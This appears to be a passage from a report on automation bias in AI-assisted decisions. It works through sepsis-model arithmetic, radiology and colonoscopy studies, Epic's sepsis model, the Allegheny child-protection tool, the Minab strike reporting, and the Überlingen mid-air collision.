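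error = w·f + (1 − w)·r

In Skitka's experiment, the aid was wrong on 12 of 100 events, so w is 0.12. Students using the aid made an average of 6.36 errors on those 12 events and 4.97 on the other 88, so f is 0.53 and r is about 0.056. They made 11.3 errors in total, compared with 16.3 for students without the aid. If f and r stayed the same, the aid would stop reducing errors once it was wrong on more than about 23% of events.

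Suppose, using invented numbers, that doctors on a ward follow 40% of a sepsis model's wrong advice and reject 5% of its correct advice. Without the model, they would make the wrong decision for 12% of patients. Advice includes the absence of an alert, which doctors take to mean "no sepsis". The model is wrong for 10% of all patients but for 40% of those on steroids, because it depends heavily on fever.

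| Patients | Share of wrong advice | Calculation | Error with the model | Error without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.05 | 8.5% | 12% |
| On steroids | 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05 | 19% | 12% |

If 100 of 1,000 patients take steroids, the model reduces total wrong decisions from 120 to 85. But among the 100 on steroids, it increases wrong decisions from 12 to 19. A hospital that evaluates only the total would conclude that the model is safe, although it harms the patients for whom it is least accurate.

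*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a similar result from outside medicine. In a field experiment with 758 consultants, AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks that the AI could not do well.

The example assumes that unaided doctors do equally well with both groups of patients, but sepsis without fever may be harder for doctors to recognise too. If they made the wrong decision for 25% of patients on steroids without the model, an error rate of 19% with it would be an improvement. The ward therefore has to measure unaided performance separately for the patients it is worried about.

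The measurement also has to separate false alerts from missing ones, because giving needless antibiotics and missing sepsis do different harm. The students in Skitka's study followed false prompts more often than they missed unannounced events, and doctors may also respond differently to the two kinds of error.

In some settings, rejecting correct advice matters more. In the simulated intensive care unit that Festor and colleagues studied, doctors accepted 17% of unsafe recommendations (f = 0.17) and rejected 29% of safe ones (r = 0.29). At these rates, doctors would reject safe advice more often than they accepted unsafe advice unless more than about 63% of the recommendations were unsafe. The formula fits this case less well, though, because a doctor who stops one safe dose can choose another.

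### Whether explanations help

An explanation could expose a model's mistake or make the mistake more convincing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups that diagnosed the same 20 cases. The first group had no AI. The second saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, the third saw a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, and the fourth saw a step-by-step account of GPT-4's reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

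Radiologists with the step-by-step account were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The other two formats produced no statistically significant improvement. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that detailed reasoning helps physicians find errors, but their figures for wrong advice only weakly support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed 30.4% of the step-by-step answers and 30.6% of the answers with little or no explanation. With the list of five, they followed GPT-4's first choice 80% of the time.

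The step-by-step format may have helped partly because GPT-4 diagnosed more cases correctly in it (80%, compared with 75% in the brief format). An analysis that adjusted for correctness still favoured the step-by-step format. But the advantage was no longer significant among cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

In an earlier randomised study by Jabbour's team, published in JAMA in 2023, explanations did little to reduce the errors caused by biased predictions. The team showed 457 clinicians a model's predictions, some of them deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in older patients. The biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the team also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had supposedly influenced the model, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference was not statistically significant.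 The highlights sometimes marked irrelevant parts of the image, so they could have revealed the bias to a clinician who knew how to interpret them.

The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. Results may differ because explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easier than doing the task alone, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). On the ward, a doctor can check "latest temperature: six hours old" in seconds. A list of the 20 measurements that most influenced the score gives the doctor more to read but no quick way to tell whether the score is wrong.

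*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes a study in which physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its recommendation before forming their own opinion. The effect was particularly strong when the recommendation came with an explanation.

### Experience protects against one error more than the other

Two recent experiments examined how experience affects radiologists' response to wrong advice. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (weak bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan once with a commercial AI program and once without it, at least four weeks apart. The program's actual output included a false alarm on ten of the scans.

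Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 radiology residents on 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each presented as text with an estimated cancer risk. They randomly assigned each resident to one of two versions of the survey. If a case's estimate was correct in one version, it was wrong in the other. The wrong estimates differed from the correct ones by 33 to 80 percentage points.

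| Experiment | Measure | Less experienced or less trained | More experienced or more trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct grades with a right suggestion, then with a wrong one | 79.7%, then 19.8% | 82.3%, then 45.5% |
| Kim and colleagues | False alarms rated "certainly not" an aneurysm, without AI and then with it | 63.3%, then 23.3% | 63.3%, then 63.3% |
| Atman and colleagues | Correct management with a right estimate, then with a wrong one | 77.3%, then 45.3% | 90.7%, then 89.3% |
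| Jabbour and colleagues | Loss of treatment accuracy from wrong predictions | 18 points | 10 points |

The less experienced group lost more in all four experiments, but the groups were small in the studies where experts seemed unaffected. Kim and colleagues had three very experienced readers, and Atman and colleagues had ten advanced residents. Jabbour and colleagues compared physicians with clinicians who had shorter training, such as nurse practitioners, but did not test the difference for statistical significance. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* also found that experts and people with more self-confidence were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

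Less experienced readers can also gain the most from AI. In the aneurysm study, the least experienced radiologists found 69% of aneurysms without AI and all of them with it, while the very experienced ones had little room to improve. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, senior residents found 55.4% of cancers without AI and 64.1% with it. Consultants improved only from 68.5% to 70.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

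Experts' resistance to advice leads to errors when the advice is right. In the ear study, professors accepted 66% of the recommendations that conflicted with their first diagnosis, whereas residents accepted at least 80%. When professors rejected a recommendation, they were right only 42% of the time. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, senior radiologists changed 21% of their diagnoses of brain scans after seeing AI advice, and junior radiologists changed 30%. Most changes in both groups were corrections.

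The formula shows that the share of wrong decisions depends on how often the model is wrong. In another invented example, junior doctors follow 60% of wrong advice and reject 3% of correct advice, while senior doctors follow 20% and reject 12%. If 10% of the advice is wrong, the juniors make the wrong decision for 8.7% of patients and the seniors for 12.8%. If 40% is wrong, the juniors make the wrong decision for 25.8% and the seniors for 15.2%. Experience therefore protects patients most when the model is often wrong, and can lead to more wrong decisions when the model is accurate.

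Confidence is a less useful guide. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists who were confident when working alone depended less on the AI, but higher confidence while using the AI went with more dependence. A hospital therefore can't assume that a doctor who feels sure of an AI-assisted decision has checked it.

### Workload and time pressure

Evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people follow a model more often. Rosbach and colleagues limited the time pathologists had for half of the images, and the pathologists depended more on the AI for those images. They did not abandon correct estimates for wrong ones more often, but when they made this error, their estimates were further from the truth. The researchers also cite studies from other fields in which time pressure reduced reliance on automation. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*,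 likewise write that workload, stress and time limits can make automation bias worse or better.

The effort needed to correct a mistake may matter more than time pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI-suggested annotations and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. An antibiotic order with the drugs already ticked has the same weakness, even when the prescriber isn't rushed.

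People may also spend less time on each case when they use an AI. In the aneurysm study, radiologists read a scan in an average of 136 seconds with AI and 179 seconds without it. If a hospital then schedules more scans per hour, radiologists lose the time they would need to look beyond what the AI has marked.

### From the laboratory to the ward

Participants in experiments may follow wrong advice more often than people at work, because their mistakes harm no one. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias gave experts tasks that matched their real work.

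Wrong suggestions are much more common in the laboratory than on the ward, which could raise or lower the rate at which people follow them. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of their later suggestions wrong, and the researchers in Pakistan planted errors in half of the cases. Participants who notice frequent errors may become suspicious, so they might follow fewer wrong suggestions than doctors who have used a mostly accurate model for months. But those doctors may also have learned where the model fails.

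*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that such learning happens on its own. In two experiments, an AI system labelled fictitious patients as either very sensitive or not very sensitive to a treatment, although all were equally sensitive. Physicians treated a series of patients and saw results that contradicted the labels, but still struggled to learn that the labels were wrong. Doctors on the ward get worse feedback, since nobody tells them which patients without alerts later turned out to have sepsis.

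Two radiologists in the aneurysm study told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up an AI finding, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. An experiment without legal consequences would leave out this pressure, which exists only at work.

Direct evidence from real clinics is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, in which researchers checked whether physicians had copied a chatbot's assessments. A program did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison covers all the notes together, so it does not show what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

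Analysts can still use laboratory rates to test how much a conclusion depends on them. In the invented example of patients on steroids, the model does more harm than good if doctors follow more than 22.5% of its wrong advice, because 0.4 × 0.225 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.12. Skitka's students followed wrong advice far more often than this, the radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues did so slightly more often at best, and the doctors in the simulated intensive care unit did so less often, at 17%. The hospital therefore cannot tell from the published experiments whether the model is safe for these patients, and would have to measure the rate among its own doctors.

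## Checking that the human has evidence the model did not shape

Doctors who follow a wrong score may have no other information to judge it by. A doctor can recognise a wrong score only with independent evidence, meaning information about the patient that the model did not produce, select or influence. If the screen shows only the score, asking the doctor to confirm it adds no evidence that the score is right.

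### How much a second check adds

Suppose the model misses 10% of patients with sepsis, and a doctor working without it misses 20%. The ward treats a patient if either of them recognises the illness, so a patient goes untreated only when both miss it. If their errors are independent, that happens to 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of patients with sepsis. In general, for miss rates p and q whose errors have correlation ρ:

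P(both miss) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The correlation is 0 if the doctor is no more likely to miss the model's missed patients than any others, and it rises as the two sets of missed patients overlap. With a correlation of 0.5:

0.02 + 0.5 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.08

Out of 1,000 patients with sepsis, the model misses 100. The doctor catches 80 of those if the doctor's errors are independent of the model's, 20 if the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and none if it is about 0.67. The doctor's overall miss rate is 20% in all three cases, so a hospital that tests the model and the doctor separately cannot tell which case applies.

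To estimate the correlation between the doctors' errors and the model's, the ward could record doctors' opinions before they see the score and later count the patients that both doctor and model missed. That count will probably be too low, making the errors look more independent than they are, because those patients are the least likely ever to get a diagnosis. For example, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) could identify sepsis only in patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics.

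The doctor's check on the model can weaken when the display replaces the raw data, the model's answer steers what the doctor looks for, the doctor and the model rely on the same faulty record, or the doctor's skill fades. The model's score can also reflect the doctor's own suspicion if that suspicion influences the model's inputs.

### A score without the data behind it

A doctor who sees "sepsis risk: 4%" and nothing else can only decide whether to trust the model in general. The doctor may notice that this particular score is wrong if they can also see the patient, the temperature and the time of the last measurement.

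A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed how people can respond to a model's wrong output when they also have other information. Workers on the county's child-protection hotline decide which calls to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that turns hundreds of items from public records into a risk score from 1 to 20. Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zero, so it displayed wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores the tool displayed with the ones it should have shown.

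The workers used the tool but did not follow it blindly. Among calls that scored high enough for the county's "mandatory" label, the share they sent for investigation rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent for investigation almost 60% of the calls that the tool had underestimated, compared with about 30% of the others.

These disagreements were not random. After investigators visited the families in that range, the county offered services to more than half of those the tool had underestimated and to 15% of the rest.

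Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. They noticed scores that were too high mainly at the top of the scale, where they needed a supervisor's approval to turn down a call with the mandatory label. They sent 66% of all calls with this label for investigation, and 57% of those that had it by mistake. The difference may arise because a worker who finds three earlier reports about a family has a reason to doubt a low score, but may find nothing as obvious when a score is too high.

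De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that workers still heard the call and could open the original records, which were correct even when the tool read a zero. The tool also gave no explanation and did not display its inputs. A list of inputs might have exposed the fault, but it might also have persuaded workers that they did not need to open the records.

The study is unusually good evidence because the decisions were real and nobody planted the errors. It cannot show that the extra information made the difference, because it had no group of workers without that information. Many of the errors were also small, and the "correct" score is only a prediction.

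### Looking where the model points

A doctor with full access to the patient may still look only for what the model suggests. After a sepsis alert, for example, the doctor might hear faint crackles in the patient's chest that would have seemed unimportant without the alert. The doctor might then write that the alert and the examination both point to sepsis.

Whether this counts as one piece of evidence or two makes a large difference. A likelihood ratio is how many times more common a finding is in patients with an illness than in patients without it. Suppose the patient's risk before either finding is 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. The alert has a likelihood ratio of 6 and the examination has one of 4. If the two are independent in patients with sepsis and in patients without it, the doctor can multiply them:

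1/9 × 6 × 4 = 24/9, or a probability of 73%

If the examination only echoes the alert, the doctor would have found "signs of infection" in a healthy patient too. The examination's likelihood ratio is then 1:

1/9 × 6 × 1 = 6/9, or a probability of 40%

At a 73% probability of sepsis, a doctor may reasonably treat for it and stop looking for other causes, but at 40% the patient more probably has something else. If the alert partly influenced the examination, the likelihood ratio might be 2, which gives 57%. To find the right figure, the hospital would have to study how well examinations distinguish septic patients from others among those who already have an alert, not how well doctors examine patients in general.

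Siddique's theory of the "competence shadow" describes the same problem among safety engineers who start from an AI-written hazard analysis, so it also applies to people who use STPA. In Siddique's example, an AI trained on general robotics analyses a robot that cares for elderly people. The AI lists mechanical failures and collisions, and the engineers who review the list do not consider how a person with dementia might respond to the robot.

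Siddique suggests several reasons for this. The AI's categories define what counts as a hazard, and checking its list is easier than searching for what it left out. Engineers also doubt a hazard that only they have noticed, and managers who see a draft appear in minutes allow less time for the work. Siddique estimates that 60 to 70% of the effort goes into checking the AI's output.

There is a little direct evidence that a model changes where doctors look. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when software marked possible polyps on the screen. The doctors may have searched less, or searched more efficiently.

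One remedy is for people to form an opinion before they see the model's output. Siddique recommends two ways to do this. In one, people and the AI work separately and a lead analyst combines the results. In the other, a person finishes an analysis and then asks the AI what is missing, although people may still give up a finding too easily if the AI's output contradicts it.

On scheduled ward rounds, doctors could write down their impression of each patient before opening the score. This would not work for an alert, which is most useful when the doctor has not thought about the patient.

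### One faulty record

Forming an opinion first does not help if the doctor and the model rely on the same wrong measurement. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients with sepsis have out-of-date vital signs in their records. The model misses 55 of these patients and the doctor misses 65. Of the other 900, the model misses 45 and the doctor 135. The overall miss rates are still 10% and 20%. If their errors are independent within each group, both miss about 36 patients with out-of-date records and 7 of the others. So 43 patients go untreated instead of 20, even though neither the doctor nor the model influenced the other.

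The call workers in Allegheny County had an advantage because the fault affected the tool's copy of the data, not the records they read. If those records had also contained the zeros, they would have seemed to confirm the score.

Press accounts of a 2026 military strike describe something close to this, but they disagree on important points. On 28 February, the first day of the US air campaign against Iran, a strike hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The US military was choosing targets with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) describes as a program for combining data and supporting decisions.

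The most detailed account of the intelligence is in 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of US reporting. US intelligence had classified the school's site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019, but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

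Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this comparison. Independent evidence existed but did not reach the reviewers. If Semafor's account is right, additional reviewers working from the same database would have approved the same target.

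Other reports give different causes. The officials quoted by 凤凰网 said some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Those staff may have assumed that unflagged information was sound, as a doctor might assume that a patient without a sepsis alert does not have sepsis. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence.

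But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development software did contain warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If so, those officials needed something other than more information. The two accounts may concern different people or different software.

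AI's role is also disputed. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. EconoTimes cites a later Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

The official findings could settle some of this, but the Pentagon had not published them by 23 October 2026. According to KEYT, members of Congress say that the investigator submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that senior officials intended to withhold it until after the November elections. Until the findings are public, analysts can use Minab as a scenario to examine in their own systems, but not as evidence that an advisory model caused the deaths.

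### Skills that fade

A doctor who has good information must still be able to interpret it. If the ward's doctors come to rely on alerts, they may get worse at recognising sepsis themselves. They would then miss more cases, which would weaken the check even if their errors stayed independent of the model's. If the model misses 10% of patients with sepsis and the doctors' miss rate rose from 20% to 30%, the share of these patients missed by both would rise from 2% to 3%.

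The review *Augmentation or erosion* found only one study with direct evidence of such a loss, by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025. It covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible polyps during colonoscopies. The study compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

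The researchers did not randomly assign examinations to the two periods. The season, a general trend or a change in the kind of patient could therefore explain some or all of the decline. After the software arrived, the patients examined without it may also have differed from earlier patients. An analysis that adjusted for several factors still found a decline, but it could adjust only for factors the researchers had recorded.

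Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without software, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

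Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had it but did not clearly keep that gain afterward. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. This group was also gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

The two studies may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in performance may be temporary and end once doctors stop using the software. Even a temporary loss would matter at a hospital that uses its model every day, because its doctors' unaided performance would be at its lowest when the model suddenly failed.

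Both studies concern a visual search, so they don't show whether doctors would lose the ability to recognise sepsis at the bedside. They also leave out people who never learned to work without the software. The call workers in Allegheny County had all learned to judge calls from the raw records before the county introduced its tool, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired later would do as well.

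### The doctor's own suspicion, returned as a score

Rismani and colleagues warned that the neonatal model might learn to detect doctors' suspicion of sepsis. Suppose the ward's model does this. A doctor suspects sepsis after an examination and orders antibiotics, and the order triggers an alert.

With the likelihood ratios used above, the examination alone raises the risk from 10% to 31%. If the alert only repeats the doctor's suspicion, the risk is still 31%, but a doctor who counts the alert as new evidence will estimate it at 73%. Researchers have tested for this problem in one of the most widely used sepsis models in American hospitals.

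Epic, a company that sells electronic record systems, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The study measured the model's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

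The model reached 0.87 when Kamran and colleagues used its scores from the whole stay, and 0.62 when they used only the scores from before the patient met the official criteria for sepsis. But in 85% of the stays with sepsis, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis) before the patient met those criteria. The model fell to 0.47 when they used only the scores from before the first such order.

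At that stage, 5% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis, about the same share as among all patients, so an alert gave the doctor almost no new information. The model used antibiotics as an input, and Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) that some of the model's data probably encode clinicians' suspicion of sepsis.

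The model's use of doctors' suspicion does not explain the whole fall, because prediction is also harder early in a stay, when the record contains less data. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders, and its score fell from 0.60 to 0.51. The score of Epic's model fell further, as one would expect if it relied partly on the orders. The study covers one hospital, and an order is only a rough sign of when a doctor first suspected sepsis.

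Epic told Becker's that other organisations had published findings of positive effects on patients. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) know of only one study that suggests the model improves outcomes. That study compared deaths before and after a hospital introduced the alert, and they consider its risk of bias high.

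Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. It does much better before treatment:

| Study | Version | AUROC before the patient met the sepsis criteria | AUROC before doctors' orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamran and colleagues | First | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | Second | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| Dutta and colleagues, one health system | Second | 0.89 | No fall before cultures or antibiotics; 0.75 before a lactate test |

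In the study by Wong and colleagues, the second version's correct flags typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the doctor's first order, depending on the hospital. So it can supply evidence that doctors have not yet acted on. But more than 100 health care organisations still used the first version in August 2025.

Wong and colleagues had to test the model while doctors were receiving its alerts, which creates another loop. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the researchers' definition of sepsis. The model could therefore help create the cases it is credited with predicting. Sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests this effect was small.

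Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model silently, so doctors never saw the scores. They report no significant loss of performance in the period before doctors recognised sepsis, although their figure for the period before a lactate test is clearly lower. The lower figure is hard to interpret because another measure of accuracy rose at the same time. The patients in that comparison may have been sicker, and sepsis is harder to tell apart from other illnesses in such patients.

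High accuracy per patient can also hide weak individual alerts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested a second version, which had not been adjusted to the local hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.86 based on each patient's highest score. At the threshold, it flagged 62% of patients with sepsis and about 12% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 5, close to the invented ward's 6. But doctors see scores one at a time, and for individual scores the AUROC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 for individual scores from a version trained on local data, so a hospital needs its own figures.

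Even a test that stops at the official onset of sepsis may make a model look better than it is. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read histories based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the definition that many models learn to predict. A model could give a warning 5 hours before that point and still be 2 hours behind the doctor. Clinicians who know that a survey is about sepsis may suspect it sooner than they would on a busy ward, so the real gap could be smaller.

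### Where the ward's evidence comes from

Analysts can look for these problems by listing everything the doctor uses to judge a score. For each item, they ask where it came from, and whether the doctor would have had it and interpreted it the same way without the model.

The human's evidence is often only partly independent of the model. If a doctor orders a blood test because of an alert, for example, the result is a new measurement and can contradict the model. But the alert determined what the doctor tested for. A normal result may correct a false sepsis alert, but it will not reveal a blood clot in the lung that nobody has thought of.

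| What the doctor uses | Where it comes from | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs on the screen | The same measurements the model reads | A model that misjudges correct data, but not a wrong measurement |
| A temperature the doctor takes at the bedside | A new measurement | An old or wrong entry in the record |
| The family's report of new confusion | Outside the model's data | A sign that the model cannot detect |
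| A nurse's concern | The nurse's own observation, unless the nurse saw the alert first | A missed case, if the nurse formed the concern independently |
| A colleague's note saying "possible sepsis" | The colleague's examination, or an earlier alert | Little, until the doctor knows which |
| A score that rises after the doctor orders antibiotics | Possibly the order itself | Little, unless the patient's measurements have also changed |

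## Deciding who has authority when advice and judgement conflict

Independent evidence helps a patient only if the person who has it can act on it. A nurse may be right that a patient with a low sepsis score is getting worse, but if the nurse can't order antibiotics, they have to persuade a doctor. Authority combines the recognised right to make a decision with the practical ability to make it, and a person can have either without the other.

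### Finding unclear authority in a control structure

Analysts can start with the arrows that lead into each person. If two sources direct the same person, analysts ask which one prevails when they disagree and whether each source has access to the other's instructions. Suppose the invented ward's managers require antibiotics within an hour of an alert, and the hospital also requires a pharmacist to approve broad-spectrum antibiotics. At three in the morning, with no pharmacist on duty, the doctor must break one of these rules. Each rule is sensible alone, so analysts notice the conflict only when they draw both rules in the same diagram.

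Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, calls it an overlap when two controllers influence the same thing. One example is the crash of an Airbus A320 in Bangalore. The pilot had switched off one flight director and assumed the co-pilot would switch off the other. The co-pilot did not, and the aircraft went into a descent mode the pilot did not expect.

Problems also occur where one controller's area of responsibility meets another's. A Milstar satellite was lost after engineers loaded the wrong data into its launch vehicle. Nobody had tested the software with the actual data, because everyone assumed that someone else was doing so. Similarly, if a patient triggers an alert while moving from the emergency department to the ward, the doctors in each place may think the others are dealing with it.

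Analysts then compare each person's responsibilities with the information and time available to meet them. Suppose one doctor covers three wards at night and must assess every sepsis alert within an hour. If ten alerts arrive in one hour and each takes fifteen minutes to check, the doctor has time to check only four in that hour, although the hospital has made the doctor responsible for all ten patients.

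Finally, they compare the written rules with what people do. A doctor may have the right to ignore an alert but expect a reprimand for doing so. Someone can also have more power than the rules give them, as when a software engineer with no clinical role sets the default alert threshold and nobody in the hospital ever changes it.

### Two instructions to one crew

All three problems contributed to a mid-air collision near Überlingen, on Lake Constance in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002. A Tupolev TU154M carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft carrying two pilots from Bergamo to Brussels. Everyone on both aircraft died. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident bureau, the BFU, reconstructs the flights from cockpit recordings, radar and radio.

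Both aircraft carried TCAS, the collision-avoidance system. It first gives a traffic advisory, a warning that another aircraft is close. If the danger grows, it gives a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or hold a certain vertical speed. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate, so if one crew gets "climb", the other gets "descend". Like the automation on Air France 447, TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote, so the accident does not show how machine-learned advice fails.

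That night a single air traffic controller in Zurich was doing the work of two because the other controller on the shift had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. The remaining controller sat between two workstations with different radio frequencies and spent most of the last five minutes guiding a delayed Airbus towards Friedrichshafen.

Maintenance work on the radar system had switched off the visual alert for aircraft getting too close to each other. The controller did not know this, because the screen did not show it and neither controller had read the written instructions about the work. The main telephone lines were also out of service, and the backup had a fault. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict more than two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich but could not get through.

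Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet. The table shows the last 50 seconds.

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Zurich control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory | Has not yet acted on the conflict |
| 43 | Hears the controller's instruction and prepares to descend | Flies level | Begins telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | "Climb" advisory, as the pilot starts down | "Descend" advisory, which the pilot follows | Loses the required separation of 7 nautical miles |
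| 29 | Acknowledges the second instruction and keeps descending | Descends | Repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | Descends | "Increase descent" advisory | Attends to the Airbus |
| 13 | Descends | Reports a "TCAS descent" by radio | Does not notice the report |
| 8 | "Increase climb" advisory | Descends | Attends to the Airbus |
| 0 | Collides at 34,890 feet | Collides at 34,890 feet | |

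The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. Three seconds after the first advisory, the copilot said TCAS was indicating a climb. The instructor in command answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The copilot asked, "Descend?" The pilot at the controls pulled back slightly, and the descent stopped getting steeper. When the controller repeated the instruction more urgently, the pilot pushed the nose down again.

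The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, ahead and to the right, when it was on their left. The instructor asked where it was, and the copilot gave the correct side. The crew had a sign that the controller's picture was wrong, but less than half a minute to interpret it.

Authority within the cockpit was unclear too. The airline's documents named the pilot in the left seat as the commander, while the aviation ministry's named the instructor in the right seat. The BFU considered the instructor in command. The copilot, who questioned the descent twice, was sitting behind them and had no official role on the flight. Nobody on board said that a TCAS advisory takes priority over the controller's instructions.

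### What the controller could not see

Under the rules for writing unsafe control actions, the controller's entry could be "The controller instructs an aircraft to descend when another aircraft on a crossing course is about to descend", and the pilot's could be "The pilot descends when another aircraft on a crossing course is also descending." TCAS belongs among the causes, so it appears in neither entry.

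In the controller's process model, sending the Tupolev down left the Boeing safely above it. That was true until TCAS gave the Boeing its advisory, seven seconds after the controller started speaking. The controller had no display of TCAS advisories and could learn of one only if a pilot reported it. The Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after receiving it. Both pilots spoke at once, which garbled the first part of the report, and a call from the Airbus, received at the other workstation, drowned out the rest. The controller had already seen the Tupolev start to descend and turned back to the Airbus.

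Leveson found this gap in an STPA of TCAS. In the control structure, TCAS and the ground controller both tell the pilot what to do, but the controller does not receive the TCAS advisory. If the advisory and the controller's instruction conflict, the aircraft could come dangerously close. TCAS's designers knew that withholding the advisory from the controller might cause problems, but they did it for technical reasons.

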